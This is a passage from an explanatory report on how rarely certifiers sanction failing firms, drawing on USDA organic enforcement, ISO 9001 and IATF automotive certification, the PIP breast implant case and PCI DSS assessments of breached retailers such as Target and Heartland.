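A certifier must first propose a suspension, which the operation can appeal to the head of the USDA agency that runs the organic programme. If the operation loses, it can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. According to USDA's *AMS Decisions*, an operation that requests a hearing stays certified until the process is over. In 2022 USDA was pursuing cattle dealers who had sold non-organic animals to organic slaughterhouses. Its actions against them were still on appeal at the end of the year, so the dealers could in principle still trade as organic.

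The table shows the outcomes of all appeals USDA closed over four years. For 2021, USDA published only percentages, so the numbers for that year are calculated from them.

| Year | Appeals closed | Proposed action upheld | Settled | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74 | 26 | 29 | 19 |
| 2021 | 70 | 22 | 32 | 16 |
| 2022 | 87 | 12 | 40 | 35 |
| 2023 | 83 | 14 | 49 | 20 |
| All | 314 | 74 | 150 | 90 |

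USDA dismisses an appeal if it arrives late or contests something that isn't open to appeal. None of the published outcomes is an outright win for the operation, but almost half the appeals ended in a settlement, and that share rose from 39% in 2020 to 59% in 2023. An operation that appeals on time therefore has a good chance of avoiding the sanction as originally proposed.

The terms differ widely. The raspberry grower agreed to give up certification of the contaminated fields and to accept an extra inspection every year. According to USDA's *Settlement Agreements*, Seenergy Foods USA accepted a two-year suspension and agreed to remove two people connected with another operation whose certificate had been revoked. Others keep their certificates in exchange for promises. Triple T Organics, a Minnesota farm that raises hogs, agreed in November 2023 to answer its certifier on time, keep proper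 records and pay its overdue fees, according to USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2023*. Nine months later USDA issued a formal decision on a proposed suspension of the farm.

Certifiers reported 27 broken settlements in 2023. Seven led to decisions against the operation, 14 ended when the operation complied after all, one led to new terms with USDA, and five were still open. USDA signed 49 new settlements that year. Some of the broken settlements dated from earlier years, so the two numbers don't give a failure rate, but breaches are clearly common.

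### When the certifier is the one failing

USDA can suspend a certifier's accreditation, but it usually asks for corrections first, and it may encourage the certifier to surrender it. More than a tenth of certifiers left the market in the five years to 2020. Two state agriculture departments stopped certifying in 2021 and 2022. One foreign certifier surrendered its accreditation in 2022, and one foreign and one American certifier did so in 2023.

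The Texas Department of Agriculture contested USDA's enforcement action against it, and USDA's *Administrator's Decision* describes the case. The department had been certifying organic operations since 2002 and had between 175 and 250 clients. In December 2016 federal auditors found numerous failures in its work. USDA sent it further notices over the next three years, several about dairies, and in August 2019 they signed a settlement with eight conditions. An audit a year later found that Texas had not met two of them. USDA sent a "final opportunity" letter in June 2021 and proposed a one-year suspension in February 2022, more than five years after the first audit.

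In August 2021 USDA auditors watched Texas inspectors visit a crop farm, a livestock farm and a food handler. All three inspections relied mainly on interviews. The inspectors went through the questions in the organic plan but didn't ask for essential records or examine equipment to confirm the answers. They missed at least two practices that broke the rules, and in their closing meetings with the operators they didn't clearly raise the problems the auditors had seen. All this happened while the auditors were present and the Texas department's accreditation was at stake. Government observers of hospital inspections also saw inspectors accept spoken assurances. Three inspections by one struggling certifier are weak evidence about the other 74, but they suggest how an annual inspection can find nothing wrong.

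Texas replied that it had corrected every failure and called the proposal federal overreach. USDA rejected its appeal in August 2022. Texas then asked for a hearing, which took place in January and February 2024. It was allowed to keep certifying farms throughout, as any certifier is while its case is pending.

The Turkish certifier ETKO had earlier kept its American accreditation after losing its accreditation in the European Union and Canada, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *FOIA Reading Room*. USDA had proposed to suspend ETKO but settled after an appeal. The Cornucopia Institute campaigns for stricter organic enforcement and was seeking records of the case at the time, so this is a critic's account.

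When a certifier gives up or loses its accreditation, the consequences for its clients are mild. They have 60 days to apply to another certifier and remain certified in the meantime. They pay for recertification, although a federal subsidy covers part of the cost. Letting them stay certified protects farmers who have done nothing wrong, but it also keeps certificates from a failing certifier in circulation.

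### The 2023 rule

Oversight of imports and middlemen was weak. Under the old rules, many brokers and traders of organic goods needed no certificate, so no certifier inspected them. In January 2023 USDA published a rule called Strengthening Organic Enforcement, and businesses had to comply from March 2024. It requires most of these middlemen to be certified and every organic shipment entering the country to have an electronic import certificate. Inspectors must trace products back to the previous certified business in the supply chain during annual inspections, and certifiers must issue standard certificates from USDA's database (Federal Register, 2023). The rule also clarifies that USDA may act against uncertified businesses and the people responsible for them.

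Conventional grain can look identical to organic grain, so tracing is the part of an inspection most relevant to frauds like Constant's. An inspector can compare how much organic grain a firm sold with how much it grew or bought from certified suppliers. If it sold more, the excess must have come from another source.

USDA spent the first six months on outreach and warning letters and began full enforcement on 19 September 2024. Between January 2024 and March 2025, certifiers took on 7,105 new handlers (a category that includes brokers and importers), of which 3,378 were American. By early December 2025, certifiers had issued about 303,000 import certificates. In 2025, 95% of the certificates matched the importer's customs filing.

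Irregularities in the 2025 certificates have already led USDA to investigate two importers of Chinese products, according to its newsletter. Both had imported goods without the certificates and sold them as organic. One importer settled with its certifier, and its supplier's certificate was suspended. The other re-exported the goods. At the port of Long Beach, sampling and document checks stopped more than 21 tons of pea protein, and USDA oversaw the exporter's suspension. Tucker reports that in 2025 USDA and customs also diverted 12,000 tonnes of goods, worth about $7.7 million, from the organic market to the conventional one.

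These individual successes don't show whether the rule has changed the share of failing operations that lose their certificates. USDA's sanction totals stop in 2022, before the rule. A new total would be hard to compare with the old ones, because the rule brought in thousands of traders, whose failures will differ from those of farmers.

Tucker, who runs the programme, told its advisory board in January 2026 that certifiers needed to deepen their skills and avoid overextending themselves. She listed gaps in their subcontractors' competence, weaknesses in tracing and in the oversight of groups of small farmers, and poor and incomplete entries in the department's public database. Anyone continuing the yearly count of suspensions past 2022 would have to start from that database.

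## How often is an ISO certificate withdrawn for failure?

More than a million organisations hold an ISO 9001 certificate, but there appears to be no published sanction rate for them. Each certifier keeps its own records, and ISO 9001 has no owner like USDA to add up the suspensions.

ISO's annual survey counts the valid certificates in each country and covers only certifiers that an IAF member has accredited, according to *The ISO Survey* from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). These totals don't show how many certificates were withdrawn. Suppose a country begins the year with 10,000 certificates, then certifiers withdraw 200, another 600 firms leave by choice and 1,000 new firms join. The next survey would show 10,200, the same number as if certifiers had withdrawn none and 800 firms had left by choice. A firm that lost its certificate in March and regained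 it by October might not affect the count.

*A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023) reports that an average of 60,132 firms a year give up or lose the certificate, about 18% of those due for renewal. On a three-year cycle, that is about 6% of all holders. The average is based on ISO data published in 2015, the latest available to the researchers. It includes both firms that gave up the certificate and firms whose certifier acted against them, so researchers have had to ask firms which of the two happened.

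### Why firms leave

Delfino and colleagues randomly chose 83 of the 237 firms that the Portuguese accreditation body's database listed as having lost ISO 9001 certification in 2015. They reached 64, of which six said they had not lost their certificate that year, so the database may contain errors. The other 58 agreed to take part, and 27 completed the questionnaire in early 2018. Firms could give more than one reason for losing the certificate. The table sorts their answers by whether they point to cost, choice or a possible sanction.

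| Reason | Firms (of 27) | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits did not justify the cost | 16 | 59% | Cost |
| Economic crisis | 10 | 37% | Cost |
| Did not comply with the standard | 8 | 30% | Possible sanction |
| Certificate expired | 8 | 30% | Unclear |
| No interest in renewing | 5 | 19% | Choice |
| Changes in the organisation | 5 | 19% | Choice |
| Too much documentation | 4 | 15% | Cost |
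| Certification is only a minimum requirement | 3 | 11% | Choice |
| External audit not carried out | 2 | 7% | Possible sanction |
| End of a contract that required the certificate | 1 | 4% | Choice |

Cost was clearly the most common reason, but eight firms, almost a third, admitted that they had not complied. The number of certificates withdrawn could be lower than eight, because some of these firms may have known they would fail the next audit and voluntarily let the certificate lapse. It could also be higher, because some firms may have blamed poor value rather than admit that they failed.

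If the Portuguese answers were typical of firms everywhere, and certifiers had sanctioned all eight firms that admitted failure, then 30% of the 6% of holders who leave each year would have lost their certificates for failure. That is a sanction rate of about 1.8%, with a margin of error from roughly 1% to 3% because the survey covered only 27 firms. The rate is close to the 1.4% typical of American organic certification, but the survey took place in one country during an economic crisis, and it is generous to assume that every admitted failure led to a sanction.

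Eleven of the 27 firms said they had not kept their procedures up to date while certified, nine had not followed them as written, and four had not taken their internal audits seriously. An auditor who found a firm ignoring its own written procedures would normally record a nonconformity. The survey didn't cover whether auditors had done so, but it suggests that a fair number of certified firms were failing part of the standard for some time before they left the scheme. Most of the firms reported that losing the certificate had not harmed their performance.

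*Reasons for decertification of ISO 9001* (Simon and Kafel, 2018) reports a larger survey of quality managers at 130 Polish organisations. These organisations had opted out of certification in 2012 and 2013, so the survey largely excludes sanctions. The main reasons for leaving were financial problems, a feeling that the certificate added little value, and internal restructuring. Some organisations left for customer-related reasons. Polish and Portuguese firms gave similar reasons for leaving voluntarily, and both groups ranked financial reasons near the top.

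Other studies differ on the main cause. Delfino and colleagues cite one that points to poor implementation of the standard, another to the cost of recertification, and a third to customers' lack of interest in the certificate. The differences may come partly from which firms were asked, since a sample of firms that chose to leave will include few whose certificates the certifier withdrew.

### The car industry's red suppliers

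The car industry has more control over its certificates. Its quality management standard for suppliers, IATF 16949, builds on ISO 9001. The International Automotive Task Force (IATF), a group of carmakers and trade associations, owns the scheme, decides which certifiers may issue certificates, and supervises those certifiers through its own oversight offices.

Even so, the IATF's public statistics don't yield a sanction rate. *Statistics and data on the IATF*, published by the German car industry's quality centre, VDA QMC, counted 93,713 valid certificates on 23 April 2026, just over two-thirds of them in China. The total includes suspended certificates, because IATF rules, unlike the general rules for certifiers, treat these as valid. VDA QMC also publishes the ten most common major and minor nonconformities as shares of all those that auditors recorded in the past year. Outsiders can look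 up whether a particular supplier's certificate is valid and learn what suppliers most often get wrong, but they can't learn how many suppliers lose their certificates for it.

The scheme is unusual in that customers can start the process of taking a certificate away. Carmakers rate their suppliers, and the American oversight office, IAOB, publishes the ratings every month. A supplier that isn't meeting a carmaker's expectations turns from green to red. IAOB's *Requirements for handling performance complaints submitted through the IATF Complaint Management System* (2026) tells certifiers to treat a red rating as a complaint and start decertification. The certifier must then meet three deadlines, all counted from the start of the process:

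- Within 10 days it decides whether to suspend the certificate. It may decline if it has verified evidence that the site wasn't responsible, that the carmaker has withdrawn the complaint and the rating will return to green, or that the carmaker accepts the supplier's dispute as valid.
- Within 60 days it carries out a special audit to check whether the supplier's corrective action worked. If the problem concerns manufacturing quality, the auditors must spend at least 30% of their time in manufacturing.
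- Within 80 days it restores or withdraws the certificate.

A supplier cannot avoid suspension or get its certificate back just because the carmaker has approved its plan. If a certified supplier stays red for six months in a row, the certifier must audit it again, and must withdraw the certificate if the carmaker has confirmed any further problems since the complaint.

IAOB issued these rules in May 2026 after carmakers complained that the process was too slow, didn't work well enough and led to inconsistent decisions. It shortened the deadlines and now requires certifiers to submit their suspension and withdrawal decisions, which it can ask them to change. The complaints suggest that certifiers had been treating similar suppliers differently, but IAOB gave no figures. Certifiers also had a reason to be patient. According to NSF, IAOB introduced a coaching programme in July 2023 that gave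 another chance to red suppliers at risk of withdrawal after failing to fix their problems within six months. IAOB's coaches attended the certifier's special audit.

The certifier Bureau Veritas reported that 22.35% of the sites it certified supplied General Motors, Ford or PSA and so could be put through the red-supplier process. Of those sites, 10.44% had been through it, or 2.33% of all its certified sites. The figures seem to cover five years, which would mean that about 2% of the eligible sites went through the process each year. They are probably several years old, since PSA merged into Stellantis in 2021.

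A site can go through the process and keep its certificate, so the 2.33% is not a sanction rate. Bureau Veritas presents its low share of red suppliers as evidence that its certification works, but its clients may have been better suppliers to begin with. Nearly four-fifths of its sites didn't supply any of the three carmakers, so a bad rating from one of the three could not put those sites' certificates at risk.

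A red rating usually means a supplier with a valid certificate was disappointing its customer. Carmakers see every delivery, while auditors see a sample of the supplier's work once a year. ISO 9001 has no equivalent rating system for most industries. A dissatisfied buyer can complain to the certifier, but no organisation collects buyers' ratings and requires certifiers to act on them.

### Visits to certified firms

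Between 2009 and 2015, UNIDO, ISO and the IAF organised something close to a re-check of ISO 9001 certification. Their assessors made one-day visits to more than 1,600 certified organisations in 14 developing countries, including India, China and Brazil. According to UNIDO's *Good Practices* (2016), an assessor toured the site, talked to managers and staff, and looked at internal audits, customer complaints and the certifier's recent reports. The assessor then graded 26 topics from 1 to 5, based on how much confidence the evidence gave them. A 2 meant that a full audit would probably find a nonconformity, and a 1 meant that there was little or no evidence that the firm was doing what the standard required.

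Typically 6–8% of the firms visited gave unsatisfactory results, and in about 1% there were serious doubts about whether the certificate was valid. These figures give buyers a rough idea of how likely a certified firm is to fall short. They don't show how often certifiers catch failures, because the visits were not repeat audits and assessors did not list specific nonconformities that could be compared with the certifier's findings.

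The first round of visits, in South and South-East Asia, produced the most detailed results. UNIDO's *ISO 9001* (2012) reports that 6% of the firms were good enough to serve as a benchmark, 43% clearly met the intent of the standard and 43% gave no reason for doubt. The remaining 8% received an overall grade of 1 or 2, which UNIDO estimated would correspond to more than 5,000 certified organisations in the region.

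Some of the individual topics looked worse. The share of firms with a grade of 1 or 2 was:

| Topic | Grade 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| Preventing nonconformities | 20% |
| Length of the first certification audit | 20% |
| Finding causes and correcting them | 17% |
| How well the certifier had carried out certification | 14% |
| Internal audits | 14% |
| Ability to supply conforming products | 5% |

Assessors doubted the certifier's work at 14% of the firms but the firm's overall implementation at only 8%, so some firms seem to have had sound systems despite poor audits. The 17% figure for finding and correcting the causes of problems matters because firms usually avoid sanctions by promising corrections.

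The 8% is probably too low, because only 46% of the firms contacted accepted a visit. Most of the others said they were too busy or lacked resources, but UNIDO thought some were probably worried about the state of their systems. If the firms that refused were twice as likely to be unsatisfactory as those that accepted, the true share would be about 12%. Some certifiers also refused to name their clients, and UNIDO expected that this had made the results more favourable. Assessors kept the results from both the certifier and the accreditation body, so a firm with a grade of 1 ran no risk of losing its certificate. UNIDO considered this confidentiality essential to persuade firms to take part.

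UNIDO tested whether an assessor can judge a firm in a day by sending its assessors to suppliers that large purchasers had described as good or bad. The bad suppliers got lower grades on a wide range of topics, and the difference was statistically significant for several. But only eight bad suppliers agreed to a visit, compared with 33 good ones. The assessors had also taken a five-day course and made practice visits together, and their grades for the same firms were mostly consistent.

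The organisations that ran the project had an interest in the result, because the visits tested ISO's standard and the work of the IAF's members. In its *Study into the value of ISO 9001* (2017), the IAF reported that accredited certification brought positive results for certified firms, their customers and whole economies. The project still produced unflattering results. Poor grades were concentrated among the clients of a few certifiers, and firms certified by local franchisees of foreign certifiers did worse than those certified by local companies or by the foreign certifiers' own branches. Who issued a certificate may therefore matter more to a buyer than the overall share of undeserved certificates.

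### Who suspends the certifiers?

If poor certificates come mainly from a few certifiers, an accreditation body could remove many of these certificates by suspending those certifiers. ANAB, an American accreditation body, publishes a list of the management-system certifiers it has suspended, with the reasons. On 31 August 2026 the list had eight entries, covering seven certifiers and going back to March 2022.

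| Certifier | Accreditation concerned | Suspended | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | All management systems | March 2022 | Withdrawn | Conflicts in Ukraine |
| Graybie | All management systems | October 2022 | Withdrawn | Financial |
| LSQA | All management systems | January 2024 | Withdrawn | Voluntary |
| SGS | Aerospace (AS9100) | August 2024 | Lifted after 12 weeks | Voluntary |
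| SGS | Aerospace distributors (AS9120) | August 2024 | Lifted after 12 weeks | Voluntary |
| American Registration Inc. | Food safety (FSSC 22000) | October 2024 | Withdrawn | Voluntary |
| CWB | Energy performance (ANSI/MSE 50028-1) | December 2024 | Withdrawn | Voluntary |
| ABS QE | Energy management (ISO 50001) | October 2025 | Lifted after 11 weeks | Voluntary |

ANAB lists the first three certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook, which suggests that their suspensions covered all their management-system work. It recorded six suspensions as voluntary, one as financial and one as related to the war in Ukraine. In four and a half years, ANAB apparently did not suspend any certifier for poor auditing, such as passing firms that should have failed.

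The label "voluntary" may conceal some such cases, because a certifier that expects to fail its assessment can ask for a suspension first. Some organic producers similarly surrender their certificates when investigators arrive. ANAB may also settle most problems by making certifiers correct their work, as USDA did with Texas for years. But a certifier reading the list would find no competitor that lost its accreditation for leniency.

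Accreditation bodies may also find it hard to detect leniency. They review the certifier's paperwork at its office and watch some of its audits. UNIDO found that auditors behaved differently with an assessor in the room. According to UNIDO, these methods work well for certifiers that act in good faith.

Two schemes in its 2016 guide went further. In Italy, where the government uses ISO 9001 certificates to decide which construction firms can bid for public contracts, the accreditation body Accredia picked client files at a certifier's office. Its assessors copied the audit reports and, usually within a week, visited the firms to check whether the reports were accurate. They also checked travel and hotel receipts to confirm that the auditors had been there for as long as they claimed. Accredia considered this much more effective than watching audits, and planned to send in a "mystery shopper"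 posing as a firm that wanted a certificate.

The telecoms industry's scheme, TL 9000, used statistics instead. Its owner, the QuEST Forum, compared the number of nonconformities each certifier recorded per day of auditing with the worldwide figure. If a certifier recorded too few, its accreditation body had to evaluate it. If the rate fell below a second threshold, the accreditation body also had to visit one of the certifier's clients to judge whether the last audit had been thorough. A certifier with excellent clients would also record few nonconformities, so a low rate was only a reason to investigate further.

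### The PIP breast implants

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, for more than a decade. European law required manufacturers of high-risk medical devices to get approval from a private body of this kind, which they chose and paid themselves. The audits resembled ISO 9001 audits, but they were legally required and a failure could injure patients.

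According to the 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

French health inspectors went to PIP's factory in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased. They found that the company had filled most of the implants it had made since 2001 with a different silicone gel from the one it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to the police that he had told staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland, and in 2013 a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

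Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved silicone. Organic inspectors now make a similar check. German courts rejected her claim, and the country's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what the law required of a certifier.

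The Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the necessary steps to find out. National law determined whether a certifier that failed in this duty owed patients compensation. Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017 because the courts there had found no evidence that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland.

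A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021. Further appeals followed.

TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it, which is true, but the certifier had given PIP time to prepare before every visit. A count of sanctions in any year before 2010 would not have included PIP, and a ninth announced audit would probably also have found nothing. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires certifiers to make an unannounced audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples of its products.

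## Why were retailers breached soon after passing payment-card security assessments?

PIP's fraud went unnoticed for about nine years. Failures in payment-card security usually surface sooner, because thieves sell the stolen card numbers to people who use them. Banks then search the victims' past purchases for a shop they have in common. A large card theft is therefore a rough outside check on the shop's last assessor. In several well-known cases, an assessor had passed the company weeks earlier.

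### Who can punish whom

Five card networks (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) set up the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain a common rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The version in force until March 2024 had 12 main requirements, such as restricting access to card data and testing security regularly, and 252 detailed ones under them. A company has to meet every requirement that applies to it.

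Merchants that handle more than a million card transactions a year must undergo an assessment, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016). The PCI Security Standards Council checks that the assessors these merchants hire are qualified, but states in *Qualified Security Assessors* that it does not endorse them or their practices. Berthiaume pointed out in *Shedding Light on PCI Compliance* (2008) that the Council does not certify merchants or enforce the standard either. The card networks rely on reports from the merchants' banks and publish nothing about individual merchants. Ten years later, the Council still described itself as a standards body with no part in enforcement.

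| Who | Role | What it can do to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Tests the merchant, which hires it | Decline to pass the company |
| Merchant's bank | Collects the assessment and reports to the networks | Pass on fines, or stop handling the merchant's card payments |
| Card network | Requires banks and their merchants to comply | Fine the bank, shift the cost of a breach, or remove a payment processor from its public list |
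| PCI Security Standards Council | Writes the standard and approves assessors | Nothing, as it can discipline only assessors |

The public lists cover processors and other firms that handle card data for merchants. Under the rules in Visa's *Global List of PCI DSS Validated Service Providers*, these firms had to renew their assessment every year. Visa marked late firms in yellow, then in red after 60 days, and removed them after 90. A processor could therefore stay listed for three months after its assessment expired.

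For a merchant, compliance matters most after a breach. Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief risk officer, described how losses are divided at a March 2014 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). The banks that issued the stolen cards first cover their customers' losses. Visa and Mastercard then shift part of the cost to the merchant, but only if investigators show that it was not complying with the standard.

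### Three companies that had passed

Hannaford, a supermarket chain in New England and New York, passed assessments in spring 2007 and February 2008. It passed the second while thieves were taking card numbers from its systems, a theft that lasted from 7 December 2007 to 10 March 2008. Digital Transactions' *Hannaford Bros. Was in Compliance with PCI When Hacked* reports that the breach exposed 4.2 million card numbers and led to about 1,800 known cases of fraud. The thieves apparently copied the numbers as they travelled from the tills for authorisation. Hannaford said it had been encrypting its data throughout 2007 and had recently upgraded its wireless encryption. It learned of the breach on 27 February and told the public on 17 March.

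Assessors test security controls on a sample of systems, and looking for intruders isn't part of their job. Passing a company that has thieves in its network therefore doesn't by itself prove that the assessor was careless.

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for other businesses. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, said that it passed its security assessment in April 2008, as it had in each of the previous four years. He said the intrusion began in May and that nothing significant had changed in between. The Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* puts the gap between the assessment and the breach at about two months. After the breach became public, Visa removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay, another breached processor, from its list of compliant firms, according to ITPro's *Visa says RBS Worldpay and Heartland not PCI compliant*.

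Removal from Visa's list is the closest this scheme comes to suspension, and by Heartland's account it changed little. The company kept processing Visa payments, assured merchants that staying carried no extra risk, and sent legal letters to competitors who were telling its customers otherwise. The blogger Dissent (2009), in *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant*, quotes Heartland as expecting to be back on the list by May 2009, and Visa did relist it. Symmetrex, a third processor that reported a breach, was missing from Visa's list in March 2009 but still on Mastercard's.

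Target, one of the largest American retailers, passed in September 2013. John Mulligan, its finance chief, told the Senate committee that it had met about 300 requirements. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report, reconstructs what followed from press and expert accounts:

- On 12 November, attackers entered Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor.
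- By 30 November they had put malicious software on most of Target's tills. They also began installing a program to send the card data out, and Target's detection system raised urgent alerts, but its security staff did not react.
- On 2 December the data started leaving the network.
- On 12 December the Justice Department told Target about the breach.

The attackers took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target had reported costs of $248 million by the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

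Despite the ignored alerts, it is not clear that Target had been failing the standard. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks, and Target rarely asked small contractors for it. But the billing system the contractor used was not technically part of the payment network. Senate staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Mulligan replied that the assessment had found the network properly divided, but said he did not know how the attackers had crossed between its parts.

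Trustwave, a Chicago firm that dominated the assessment business, had passed Target, and the Star Tribune counted at least six other companies, including Heartland, that were breached after a clean review from the firm. The real number may be higher, because the newspaper could check only the processors on Visa's public list. Trustwave had carried out thousands of assessments, most with no known breach afterwards, and any assessor with that many clients will have some that are breached by chance. Outsiders can't tell whether Trustwave's clients were breached more often than other assessors' clients, because Visa and Mastercard keep secret which assessor each merchant uses.

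### The claim that no breached company was compliant

Richey told the Senate committee that Visa had not yet seen a company that was fully compliant when it was breached. Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, made the same claim about the cases it had investigated, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*. If they are right, the standard works and the breached companies were at fault for no longer following it.

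Hannaford and Heartland used "compliant" in a different sense from Visa, as the security blog SecureState pointed out in March 2009. The two companies meant that they had passed their annual assessment. Visa meant that a company was meeting every requirement at the moment of the breach, as forensic investigators later reconstructed it. Both claims can be true if the company stopped meeting a requirement between the assessment and the breach.

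Companies do let their security slip after passing an assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* collects results from interim checks, which assessors sometimes carry out several months before the annual assessment is due. The results come from Verizon's own assessors and five other firms, and nearly all the companies checked had passed an earlier annual assessment.

| Year | Companies meeting every requirement at the interim check | Average share of controls not in place |
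|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The fall to 14.3% is less dramatic than it looks. Verizon's 2023 percentages fit a sample of about 63 companies, nine of which met every requirement, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 25%. Verizon also thinks that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted many companies. It considers its 2021 results unreliable because the pandemic cut the number of assessments, and it doesn't claim that its sample represents all companies. Verizon sells help with compliance, so it has some interest in showing that compliance is hard to keep up.

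Even in 2023, the average company had more than 95% of its controls in place. A company that misses even one is not fully compliant, so many of the failing companies were probably close to passing. But some common failures were serious. About a quarter of companies had not installed critical security updates within a month, as required, and a fifth could not show that they had scanned their systems from outside in each of the past four quarters. Fewer than half met every part of the main requirement on regular security testing.

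Like the hospital back-checks, the interim checks cannot show whether a failure is new or was missed at the last inspection, and here the gap between inspections is months rather than weeks. Verizon interprets the failures as lapses since the last assessment, but some may have existed when the retailer passed. Verizon itself said in 2015, as Digital Transactions reported, that a pass covers only the sites and systems the assessor selected.

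Hannaford is hard to explain as a company that passed and then lapsed, because it passed its assessment in February, during a breach that lasted from December to March. If Visa is right that breached companies were not compliant at the time, the assessor probably passed Hannaford while it was still failing the standard. The only other explanation consistent with Visa's claim is that Hannaford had a weakness in December and fixed it by February without noticing the thieves. If neither happened, a compliant company was breached.

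### When the claim can't be wrong

If complying with PCI DSS gave no protection, breached companies would be compliant about as often as other companies. Few companies were compliant, and 88.9% failed the interim check in the 2014 edition of Verizon's report. At that rate, if Visa had examined ten breaches, the chance that all ten victims were non-compliant would be 0.889 to the power of 10, or 31%. Finding no compliant victim among ten would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the standard works.

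Richey did not say how many breaches Visa had examined, but it was probably many more than ten. With 50 breaches, the chance falls to about 0.3%, which would make luck an implausible explanation. The standard might protect companies that follow it, but investigators may also look much harder after a breach than assessors do before one. Investigators know that somebody got in, can follow the intruder's path, and need to find only one failure among 252 requirements.

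To separate these explanations, the same investigators would have to be equally thorough in examining a random sample of companies that had passed and had not been breached. If they found a failure at nearly all of those too, the failures at breached companies would not show what caused the breaches. Neither Visa nor Verizon appears to have published such a comparison.

The claim becomes impossible to refute if investigators treat the breach itself as proof of non-compliance. One of the 12 main requirements is to protect all systems and networks from malicious software. On a literal reading, a company with malicious software on its tills has failed that requirement, so no company breached in this way could count as compliant. SecureState's author took the fairer view that a company running proper antivirus software had met the requirement even if the attackers got past it, and that investigators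 should look for a separate failure, such as firewall rules that let the stolen data out.

Outsiders cannot tell which approach the card networks took. According to Dissent, Visa had not publicly explained as of March 2009 how Heartland and RBS WorldPay had failed the standard. Target told investors that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant because they almost always find breached companies non-compliant. The networks also benefit financially from a non-compliance verdict, which lets them shift costs to the merchant. The verdicts may still be right, but to test Visa's claim, outsiders would need to know which requirement each company had failed and what evidence showed that the failure came before the breach.

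### What happened to the assessors

Carr complained in August 2009 that the assessors' contracts left Heartland no grounds to sue them over what he called false reports. The security analyst Rich Mogull replied that an assessor's job is to check a company against the minimum standard, and that Heartland was responsible for its own security. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued Trustwave and Target but soon withdrew the case. In 2018 two insurers that had covered Heartland sued Trustwave to recover about $30 million.

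The Council began reviewing assessors' work in 2008. It reviews each firm every year or two, using reports the firm submits with clients' names removed, according to SC Magazine. The Council's general manager, Bob Russo, said reviewers looked at the reports and the evidence behind them for signs of rubber-stamping. Unlike Accredia's assessors in Italy, the Council's reviewers seem to have relied on what assessors sent them, without visiting the assessors' clients.

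An assessor whose work falls short goes into "remediation", a form of probation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* lists reasons that include missing documentation, weak internal quality control and lapsed insurance. The firm can keep assessing clients during remediation, and the Council declared "full confidence" in every assessor on its list, including those on probation.

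The PCI Council put Trustwave in remediation, but only for its separate business of assessing payment software. Trustwave was the only one of the 79 listed payment-software assessors with this status, according to Digital Transactions' *PCI Council Puts Trustwave’s Payment-Software Assessment Practice ‘In Remediation’*. The Council would not say why. Trustwave had to notify its customers but described the period as "business as usual", and its assessments of merchants were not affected.

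The Council can also revoke an assessor's status. It revoked that of a firm called CSO on 3 August 2011, after CSO failed to correct its practices to the Council's satisfaction. The Council cited processes meant to ensure competence and professional ethics, so this was a sanction for poor auditing. ANAB's list of suspended certifiers contains nothing comparable. But Dark Reading reports that companies CSO had already passed kept their status, though the Council recommended that they hire a new assessor to look for weaknesses CSO might have missed. Clients still waiting for the Council to confirm their results had to find another assessor.

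It is unclear how many assessors have left under pressure. Russo said in 2011 that several had gone into remediation and that some firms had left the programme voluntarily. Some of the firms that left may have expected to lose their status.

In March 2016 the FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to order nine assessors, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon's security business, to explain how they worked, how they dealt with clients and what other services they sold. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the FTC also asked for the number of assessments each firm carried out in a year, its revenue from them, the percentage of clients it found compliant and at least two sample reports. Data Protection Report (2016) adds that the questions covered how assessors bid for contracts and staffed the work.

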